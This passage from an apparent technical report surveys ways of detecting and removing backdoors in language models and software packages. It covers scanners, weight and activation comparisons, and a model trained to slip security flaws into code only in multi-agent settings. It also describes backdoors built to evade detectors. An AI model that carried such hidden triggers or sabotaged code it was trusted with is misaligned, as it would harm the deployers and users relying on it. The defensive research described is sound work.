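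Individual percentages need care too, because results in the replication of *Sleeper Agents* changed when the base model or the optimiser did. A figure like Zhan and colleagues' 20% therefore describes one model and one course of training. This also affects research on defences. The replication's researchers cleaned three sleeper agents made by other people just by fine-tuning them on ordinary helpful answers, with little damage to the models' abilities. Almost any cleaning method would have looked effective on those three, so a fair test needs models whose planted behaviour has already survived simple methods.

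## Experiments in searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually gets little besides the weights, so an auditor checking it for a backdoor has to work without the training data, the trigger or any description of the planted behaviour. If the cryptographic assumptions behind undetectable backdoors hold, no efficient method can succeed on every possible model, but one might still succeed on the models people use. Researchers test this by planting backdoors in some of their own models and checking whether a detector can pick those out.

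### A competition with hidden models

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a competition of this kind, called TrojAI, in 2020. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organisers trained 19,264 models over a series of rounds and planted backdoors, which they call Trojans, in about half. The models ranged from tiny networks that sort PDF files to language models with 9 billion parameters. Only 194 models, or 1%, belonged to the rounds on large language models.

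In a detection round, teams usually received some labelled models to practise on. They then submitted a detector as a finished program, and the US standards agency NIST ran it on models the teams never saw, which prevented them from working out the answers by hand. Teams could still submit about twice a day and adjust their detectors to the scores, so in many rounds NIST kept a further hidden set of models to check for overfitting, meaning that a detector had become tuned to the test models rather than to backdoors in general.

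The main score was eventually the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high overall AUC can hide poor performance on some types of backdoor. While preparing a round on models that detect Android malware, the organisers tested existing backdoor detectors, and the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on backdoors planted by one method.

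### Reading the weights or working backwards

The teams relied mainly on two approaches. The first, weight analysis, examines a model's weights without running the model on any input. The auditor computes statistics on the weights of a reference set of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. The auditor then trains a classifier to recognize which statistics go with a backdoor and applies it to the suspect model. This is fast, and it worked best on small models with a good reference set. Reese and colleagues report that in large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

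The method also depends on how the models were made. If they all descend from one public model, a backdoor is easier to spot because it appears as an odd change from the original. Models trained from scratch differ from each other anyway, so a backdoor stands out less. The organisers trained from scratch where they could, to make the task harder, but they couldn't afford to for large language models.

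Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from its output. For a classifier of road signs, the auditor takes each possible answer, such as "speed limit", and searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer to many different pictures. Most answers should need a large change, so an answer that needs only a small one suggests that somebody planted a trigger for it. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew, although it takes much more computing than weight analysis.

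Language makes the search harder. A program can change a pixel's colour slightly and check whether the result improves, but it can't change a word by a small amount in the same way. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token triggers. The auditor also can't work back from a short list of possible answers, because a language model can write anything. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

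One early round on language models was easy, though, because the training that planted the backdoor had also taught the models to complete the trigger phrase from its first word. The organisers considered this a flaw in their test and changed how they made the backdoors, so that a triggered model would, for example, answer a question properly and then advertise an invented product. Microsoft researchers later built a scanner that exploits much the same weakness.

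### Faults that nobody planted

TrojAI also found what it calls natural Trojans, which are false shortcuts that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. For example, a model may treat grass as a sign of a cow because most of its training pictures of cows were taken in fields. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

Detectors can't easily tell the two apart, and false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Some came from models that made a lot of mistakes. Others came from adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to fool a model, even one that was trained honestly. To reduce false alarms, the organisers made their models as accurate and as resistant to such inputs as they reasonably could. Nobody prepares the models on a public hub this way, so false alarms are probably more common there. An alarm may also point to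 a real weakness without being evidence of an attack.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that uses the model itself to find likely trigger phrases, which avoids searching all possible phrases.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. Backdoored models often respond by reciting the examples that taught them the backdoor. Depending on the model and the backdoor, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of these outputs on average.

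2. It looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA sequences. It keeps the fragments from the largest group of similar outputs.

3. It cuts these fragments into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few test prompts and calculates a score.

4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

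The score for a candidate x is an average over the test prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)].

A measures attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier words as it processes later ones. A backdoored model gives the trigger unusually little weight when it processes the words of the prompt, as if it were handling the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. It falls sharply when a trigger leads to one fixed response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three measures.

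Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors were versions of the two backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
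| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five misses on the fixed sentence, the scanner selected pieces of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, and in the single miss on insecure code, the trigger was not in the list of recurring fragments. Backdoors are often imprecise, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the planted response about half the time, so an auditor doesn't need to recover the whole phrase.

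Two earlier scanners did worse on the same models, and worse than their own papers had reported. One detected none of the fixed-sentence backdoors unless it was given the exact planted sentence. Published detection rates evidently depend a great deal on which models the researchers choose, so Microsoft's figures may not hold for other models either.

### What the detection figures cover

None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike.

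Even a low false-positive rate would be a problem on a public hub, where backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and, on average, fewer than one with a backdoor. The scanner could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, and Microsoft recommends it only as one part of a wider defence.

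Only the scanner's first two steps work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the scanner as a whole. The last step has to detect a change in behaviour. For the fixed sentence, the scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and raises an alarm if the answers become much more alike. For insecure code, it uses a separate program to look for vulnerabilities and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles their frequency. The balance between A, H and D also differs between the two tasks. These two checks alone would give no reason to flag a model that left allergies out of a patient summary. The researchers say that others could add checks for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour first.

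The published results for the clean models also cover only the check on fixed sentences, so the false-alarm rate of the code check is unknown. The code check uses just 20 coding prompts for each of the ten candidates, so a harmless phrase could look like a trigger by chance.

How the researchers planted the backdoors may also have helped. Half of the examples in the fine-tuning data for the fixed sentence contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. When Souly and colleagues poisoned a model during its first training, 250 documents among millions were enough to plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model poisoned that way would reproduce its poisoned training data as readily.

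Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own model. Nobody has tried it on models that also handle images or sound.

### Triggers that are meanings

All of these backdoors had a short, fixed phrase as their trigger, but Krčo and colleagues mention a trigger made up of several small pieces of text spread over a conversation. A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, which a user might express in thousands of ways.

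Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on a backdoor they built with this kind of trigger. The scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and they found only weak evidence that it had. This suggests that the scanner would work poorly on triggers based on meaning, but some of the difference could be because only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main experiment. Their own method did better, but it needs a second model for comparison.

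Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on an easier task, in which the auditor already knows the planted response and wants to find out what triggers it. One of their models, for example, refused to answer any prompt related to fruit. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would make it give the planted response to ordinary prompts, then checked which known concepts that change resembled.

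This method worked on all three of their toy models. In one case, a researcher planted the backdoor and another found the trigger knowing only the response. The method then failed in two more realistic settings. In one, the researchers had taught a model the false claim that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, they could make the model produce it but could not work back to peanuts. They also tried versions that don't require knowing the response, which is closer to an auditor's real position, but dropped them early because they failed on the simplest toy model.

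*From Poisoned to Aware* further trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger. If this worked for triggers defined by meaning rather than exact wording, an auditor could find them by asking the model. But a model trained to output a trigger phrase won't necessarily be able to describe a situation that acts as a trigger.

### Features that recognise a trigger and features that control the behaviour

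Finding a backdoor doesn't show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside a model between the trigger and the planted behaviour. It uses Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. One phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

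The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that helps interpret a language model. The language model represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, and the sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a language. The researchers looked for features that became active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They then switched these features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and switched them on in prompts without the trigger to see whether the language changed.

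Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the outcome. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention component detected French-triggered prompts without error. Switching it on produced French only 1% of the time, and switching off the selected features in that component did nothing to stop the backdoor.

The features that mattered were in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. Switching off a selected group of them cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. With no trigger present, switching on one feature produced French 89% of the time. For German, switching features off reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but switching them on almost never produced German, perhaps because the model had seen so little German. By the last layer, the features the researchers found only reflected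 the choice of French, and removing them had no useful effect.

An auditor who finds a feature that recognises a trigger could therefore use the feature as an alarm, but deleting it might leave the backdoor fully working. Antoun and colleagues could tell the two kinds of feature apart only by running the model with the trigger, which a real auditor doesn't have.

The researchers partly simulated this situation by training some autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger. Features from these autoencoders could still switch the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But the researchers chose those features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so the test wasn't fully blind. They conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires such comparisons. They expect other backdoors with fixed phrases to divide into similar roles, though perhaps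 in different parts of the model, but they base this on one harmless behaviour in one family of models.

### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI added rounds on removal in its last year, since throwing away an expensive model is a costly way to deal with a backdoor. It scored each attempt by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀,

where A₀ and A₁ are the rates at which the trigger works before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. A perfect repair scores 1. Making the model useless scores 0, even if the backdoor goes too.

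Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem. The methods they tried can reduce the threat, but the owner can't be certain that nothing remains. Repair also reduces ordinary performance somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean to begin with.

More recent results look better. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for words that get a model to obey harmful requests, then delete the neurons most involved, only 0.1% of the total. Across six models, this cut the success rate of backdoors by more than 95% and kept an average of 97% of normal performance. Those results would be a fidelity of about 0.92 on TrojAI's scale.

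This method, too, starts from a known kind of behaviour, obeying harmful requests. After a 95% reduction, a backdoor that had worked on 70% of triggered prompts could still work on 3.5% of them. That may be tolerable if triggers are rare, but in a deployment where every request contains the trigger, about 35 in every thousand answers would be bad.

The owner of a real model would have trouble measuring this, because calculating A₀ and A₁ requires the trigger. Without it, a successful repair looks the same as one that has only suppressed the behaviour temporarily, as the pirate training did in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two. Its models report detecting the trigger before they act on it, so the researchers can see whether cleaning has removed the detection or only the action.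 The triggers include the user's location, network address and language, which are much closer to the features of a real deployment than a rare phrase is.

### How far this applies to one deployment

Some triggers that single out one deployment are fixed strings, such as the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used in their experiment. A hospital's name in a system prompt would be similar. Microsoft's scanner might recover such a name if the model had memorised examples containing it. This is an inference, because the scanner's published tests put the trigger directly before a user's question, not in a system prompt or file path, and used planted responses that software could easily recognise.

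Other deployments have no single string that identifies them. They may differ instead in the kind of patient, the mix of tools or the way the staff write. For language models, the closest evidence comes from the experiments on triggers defined by meaning, where methods that weren't given the planted response have done poorly unless they had another model for comparison.

TrojAI built situational triggers, but in simulated agents that move around a small world. One agent drove towards a target and avoided an obstacle until other vehicles took up certain positions around it, then headed for the obstacle. This shows that someone can plant a trigger that depends on events in the agent's surroundings. It provides little evidence about finding such a trigger in a language model because, according to Reese and colleagues, detection methods needed a lot of new work each time the teams moved to a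 different kind of AI.

Unlike an outside auditor, a hospital knows its own name, prompts and tools. It could give these to a scanner as candidate triggers, so the scanner wouldn't depend on the model leaking them, which is the step that failed on three of Microsoft's models. The hospital would still need a way to recognise a bad answer, and none of these studies tested a scanner this way.

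## Comparing a component with a reference version

An auditor who has a trusted version of a component can check what changed, which is usually easier than checking whether anything is hidden. The comparison is exact for code, but most of a model's weights may have changed for innocent reasons, so researchers compare what the two models write or how they process the same text.

### Published packages and their source

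The code in a package registry can differ from the code in the library's public repository, as the event-stream attack showed. *PyRadar* (2024), a study of packages on PyPI, describes a program that computes a checksum for every file in the package and in the repository, then lists the "phantom files" that appear only in the package.

Most phantom files have an ordinary explanation. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) counted 123,000 in the npm updates it examined, 89.4% of which were JavaScript files that a build tool may have generated from the source. It counted 146,564 on PyPI, 84.4% of which came from one package that included the source of its own website. Careless comparisons also produce false alarms, for example when they overlook repositories nested inside other repositories.

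The auditor also needs the right repository. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on reproducible packages, describes a test on about 14,000 Python packages in which phantom files were a useful sign that a package had been matched to the wrong repository. A long list of phantom files may therefore mean that a package names somebody else's repository as its source.

Comparing a new release with the previous one often gives a shorter list of differences to check. It would have shown the malicious line that postmark-mcp added in its sixteenth version. But it can't reveal anything that was there from the start, and it must also cover dependencies, since event-stream's malicious code was in one of its dependencies.

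### Rebuilding with independent tools

Many programs reach users as machine code compiled from source code. A reproducible build makes it possible to check that the two match. Developers fix the tools and settings and remove incidental variation, such as the time of the build, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. If Orion's build had been reproducible, SolarWinds could have exposed the backdoor by rebuilding the program on a separate, clean system and comparing the files.

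Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explained how such a check could fail. A compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler has to translate. Suppose a tampered compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and copies its tampering into any new version of the compiler it builds. The attacker can then delete every malicious line from the compiler's source. The source will look clean, but compiling it with the tampered compiler will produce another tampered compiler. If two people use it to build the login program, their files will be identical and both will contain the backdoor.

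The idea was not entirely new. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) also cites a 1974 US Air Force evaluation of the Multics operating system. Diverse double-compiling is David Wheeler's answer to the attack, and *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes it at length. The method needs the suspect compiler A, the source code S that A supposedly came from, and an independent compiler T.

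1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should behave as S describes, although its machine code differs from A's because T translates differently.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, S, and came from compiling S with itself, A and B implement the same program. They must therefore produce the same output from S, so C is identical to A. A difference means that A doesn't match its source, or that something in the build varies from run to run. T can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain an attack that affects this compiler. An attacker would have to tamper with both A and T to pass the test.

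Nobody can check a language model in quite the same way, because retraining is very expensive and two untampered training runs give different weights. Compressing a model is more like compiling a program, so the hospital could download the developer's full-precision weights, run the same version of the compression tool with the same settings, and compare the result with the repackager's file. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, the files should match. A hospital that can do this may as well use the copy it compressed itself.

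### Templates and datasets

A chat template is short enough for a person to compare with the developer's original line by line. Honest repackagers also make changes for compatibility, so someone has to read the differences. An added instruction hidden from users should be easy to notice. The hospital would need to repeat the comparison at every update, because the attacker of November 2026 published clean templates and replaced them later.

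For a dataset, checksums of individual records show which ones a new version added, removed or altered. If thousands of records changed, a reviewer also needs a summary of how the content differs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers tools for this, including a simpler method in which a language model compares pairs of documents and summarises the differences. Such summaries can reveal a new topic or a change of tone, but they would probably miss data like Draganov and colleagues', which contained no mention of the preference it passed on.

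### Changes in the weights

An exact list of the differences between two sets of weights is easy to produce but nearly useless. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is the same size as the model in Bonn, kept 86% of its weights, but about 94 billion still changed. In the models that the researchers examined layer by layer, the changes were spread across almost every part of the network, so there was no small region to inspect.

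The overall pattern of changes is more informative than any single number. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change in each layer. They then monitor the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The monitor raises an alarm when the activations' alignment with one of these directions falls outside the range seen so far. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged 93 to 100% of triggered uses the first time they occurred, and under 1% of ordinary test questions.

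The monitor is best suited to rare triggers, because after each alarm it widens its range of normal values to include those it just flagged. If every request from a hospital contained the trigger, the monitor might flag the first and accept the rest. Setting the normal range from the hospital's own traffic would be worse, because the trigger would count as normal from the start.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They made 4,760 small sets of weight changes, each making a model bring up a certain topic after a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. With one Qwen model, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for naming the hidden topic, compared with 1.21 when they asked the model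 without the adapter.

An adapter trained to name the code instead got none of the 100 right on any of five models. The topic adapter was also almost useless on models that had learned news stories, scoring 1.25. An auditor would therefore need an adapter trained on something close to the real backdoor. Still, a hospital that knows its own prompts would gain more from learning the planted behaviour than from learning the trigger.

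*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights. It ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the token matches the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. A hospital could check whether pieces of its own name rank near the top. The study compares this method with others on several kinds of backdoor, including some designed to evade particular methods. It describes its score as a way to evaluate methods, not as a detector.

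### Comparing what the models write

Someone who can't see a model's weights can still send the same prompts to two versions and compare the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one of their methods, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions into general claims, such as "this version gives more dangerous advice". The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

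The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One version used tables in 0.7% of answers and the other in 13.9%. It also detected a model trained to give risky financial advice, although the harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of the test cases.

It failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never showed in the answers to these prompts, few of which could have revealed it. Prompts taken from general conversations would miss a backdoor tied to one deployment in the same way. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the behaviour of interest, and say these methods need much more testing before anyone relies on them alone for a safety audit.

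### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Two models' activations can differ even when their answers look the same. Haselhorst and colleagues use such differences to look for a hidden condition without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. Their method requires the suspect model and an "anchor", a public model they assume is clean.

They begin by fine-tuning a copy of the anchor to imitate the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. Let hₗˢ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and hₗʳ(x) the copy's. Training adjusts the copy's weights to minimise

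average over x of Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖².

The copy picks up the suspect's normal habits, including any harmless effects of fine-tuning. But if the trigger is rare, the ordinary prompts won't contain it, and the copy has no opportunity to learn how the suspect reacts to it. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure the remaining gap, or residual:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x))].

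The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so the residual is small where the models agree. The residual should be large for prompts that contain the trigger and, usefully, for prompts that only resemble it. The researchers calculate it at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so nobody has to recognise a bad answer.

The researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten new prompts, covering ordinary requests and a few subjects close to the triggers. The model had no information about the backdoors. They then ranked the groups by residual and scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. A perfect order scores 1, and the last column of the table gives the average score for a random order.

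| Suspect model | When its unusual behaviour appears | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic backdoor | The user is in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal backdoor | The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Copy of a sleeper agent | A deployment tag appears | 0.40 | 0.17 |
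| Poisoned Llama 2 | A secret phrase unlocks harmful answers | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Multiple-choice questions, unless a password is present | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 | Topics sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Topics sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 |

As a check, the researchers scored each model's ranking against the groups relevant to the other models. Those scores were mostly no better than chance, so the prompts themselves don't seem to be producing the result.

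The federal backdoor is the closest of these to a condition tied to one deployment, because it depends on who the user claims to be as well as what they ask. The model favours redistribution if a user says they work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy. If only one of these is true, it answers normally. The software in Brussels puts the clinician's role in every prompt, so it would automatically supply the part of such a condition that depends on the user's identity.

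The ranking picked up the two halves of the trigger separately. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer were each about three standard deviations above the average group, although neither reliably set off the backdoor. An auditor could learn from this that the model responds oddly to policy questions and to claims of legal authority, but would have to guess that the two combine to trigger the backdoor. The residual also separated real triggers from near misses less clearly for this backdoor than for any of the other seven in the study.

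The researchers doubted Microsoft's scanner because of their results with the Harry Potter model. Only one of the 512 samples the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, though this wasn't a full trial of the scanner. When the researchers ranked the samples by residual, the relevant one came second, behind a meaningless number. Combining the scanner with residual ranking might therefore work well.

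They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. These worked on at most 48% of triggers, down from 100%, and the researchers conclude that hiding a backdoor this way largely ruins it. But a fault in half of one hospital's answers would still do plenty of harm, and in the version that worked on 48% of triggers, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st.

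### Prompts near the trigger

An auditor using general prompts can only find a trigger that recognisably resembles other prompts, such as the topic of Harry Potter, which people can raise in many ways. An arbitrary code resembles nothing else, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate one from ordinary prompts. The poisoned Llama model scored well because its handling of harmful requests had changed in general, so an auditor can learn little about the secret phrase from that score.

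A hospital's name may be nearly as arbitrary, but the hospital can include its own prompts among those it scores. It would have to keep them out of the earlier matching step, or the copy would learn the hidden behaviour too and the gap would disappear. Medical prompts might also produce a large residual because they are unlike the conversations used for matching, so the hospital would need similar prompts from elsewhere for comparison. Nobody has tested the method this way, or on models above 9 billion parameters, and Bonn's model is more than 70 times that size.

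Several other strong results depend on having text that contains the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts to see which internal features change. In a small test on a sleeper agent, *Concept Influence* (2026) found the training records responsible for the backdoor with a score of 0.946 out of 1. The method was given no description of the trigger, but it had learned its features partly from data that contained the sleeper examples. A targeted hospital would have such data, but an outside auditor wouldn't.

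### Traces that show on unrelated text

Some fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model reads text unrelated to what it learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. They averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They then translated this average difference into related words. They also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write.

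An AI agent given these activation results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances. Specific details were harder to identify, and the agent with the activation results got a high grade on only 30% of the models.

Minder and colleagues warn that these models were unusually easy to interpret. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. Broad training for conversation left almost no traces. A supplier who plants a backdoor as a small part of ordinary fine-tuning might therefore leave much less to find. Most of the 33 models also had no trigger.

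A crosscoder is a network that learns one set of features to describe the activations of two models, so an auditor can look for features that belong to only one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder can wrongly report a feature as new. It may shrink the original model's version of a shared feature to zero, or fail to capture that the original represents the same concept through a combination of other features.

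It can also miss small changes because it uses most of its capacity on what the models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recommends training on the differences between the models' activations instead. A backdoor then appears as a consistent shift when the trigger is present, with less unrelated material.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the crosscoder to give more weight to differences between models. The modified version found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten narrowly trained models, compared with six for the best earlier version. The paper reports no false positives, but that figure counts models in which a method found nothing useful, so it measures misses. The actual test for false alarms compared two identical copies of a model and correctly found no difference. A harder test would compare a model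 with an honestly fine-tuned version of itself, which is the comparison a hospital would usually need to make.

### Whether the reference is clean

Most models on Hugging Face descend from a known base model, so a reference is often available. But if somebody poisoned the base model's training data, its descendants may inherit the backdoor, and comparing a descendant with the base might show no suspicious difference. Similarly, two people who rebuild a program with the same tampered compiler can get matching copies that are both compromised. Wheeler's remedy was to use a compiler from another source, and the equivalent for models is to use a reference model from another developer.

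Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the anchor for two of their backdoored Qwen models. The scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance would give 0.28. For one model, none of the ten groups ranked highest by the cosine measure was relevant. An anchor from another family is less likely to share a planted backdoor, but it differs from the suspect model in so many other ways that the backdoor is harder to see.

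Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama and Qwen models. They found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama that produced claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature they hadn't known to look for, which made an OpenAI model refuse requests on copyright grounds.

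Most of the features that seemed unique to one model turned out not to matter. Results also varied between training runs. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five runs, but the American one appeared in only four. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find things to investigate, and make no claim about how the features got there.

### Whether anyone meant it

Knowing where a difference came from doesn't show whether anyone intended it. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with its base model, prompts on topics sensitive in China produced the largest gap of all 518 prompt groups by one measure. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such gap, which suggests that something in Qwen's later training caused it. The researchers call the behaviour deliberate in one appendix, but they correctly say in their limitations section that the comparison can't establish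 intent.

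## Testing a component in the deployer's own setting

The methods so far compare one model, package or template with another. A deployer can also keep the model the same, change its setting and see whether its behaviour changes. This works without access to the weights, and it tests directly for the difference in behaviour between one setting and the rest that defines a deployment-keyed backdoor.

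### A model that is safe only when it works alone

In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) built a model that passes its tests in one setting and fails them in another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write secure code when the prompt described an AI model working alone. When the prompt suggested a multi-agent system, in which several AI models divide up a job and use each other's results, the model wrote code that worked but contained one hidden security weakness.

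The researchers wrote 63 short programming tasks, used 45 for training and kept 18 for testing. In the tests, they put different descriptions of the setting in front of the same tasks. Each row of the table covers 108 attempts, six per task.

| Setting described in the prompt | Human review promised? | Attempts with vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Yes | 0 of 108 |
| Single agent | No | 0 of 108 |
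| Single agent, with multi-agent vocabulary | Yes | 0 of 108 |
| Multi-agent | Yes | 105 of 108 |
| Multi-agent | No | About 108 of 108 |

The prompts with multi-agent vocabulary still described a model working alone. The model wrote secure code in response to them, so it wasn't just reacting to certain words. Wang and Mannby also varied human review to test whether the model misbehaves when it expects nobody to check its work. That explanation fails too, because the model wrote secure code as an unsupervised single agent but not as a supervised agent in a multi-agent setting. The original Qwen model, without the extra training, wrote almost no vulnerable code in any setting.

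The researchers got these counts from checkers they wrote, one for each type of weakness. Bandit, an independent security scanner, found weaknesses in about 67% of the multi-agent attempts and none of the single-agent ones. It recognised only six of the nine types as medium or high severity, so a company relying on it would have undercounted the weaknesses but still seen the difference between multi-agent and single-agent attempts.

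The model also wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of attempts when tested with five kinds of multi-agent clue that were absent from its training, such as messages from other agents in a log. A version trained on three kinds of clue instead of nine did so in only 18.5% of attempts, but its training set was also smaller, so the difference could come from either the variety of clues or the amount of data. A deployer therefore can't assume that unusual wording in its prompts will keep it safe.

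Two replications, one with a coding version of the same Qwen model and one with a new random start, gave 100% on the unfamiliar clues and 0% for a single agent. Nobody has repeated the experiment on another family of models. The researchers tested the model only with prompts that described a multi-agent system, not inside a working one.

There were no failures in 108 single-agent tests, so by the rule of three the failure rate in that setting is below about 3%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the 108 attempts were repeats of 18 tasks. It doesn't apply to the multi-agent setting, where the failure rate was close to 100%.

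### An auditor that nearly always said yes

Wang and Mannby then asked a leading AI model to act as an auditor. In each run, it received 36 unlabelled examples of a model's work, drawn from both single-agent and multi-agent settings. They did ten runs on the backdoored model and ten on the original Qwen model as a clean control.

| Auditor's answer | Backdoored model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
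| A hidden policy exists | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

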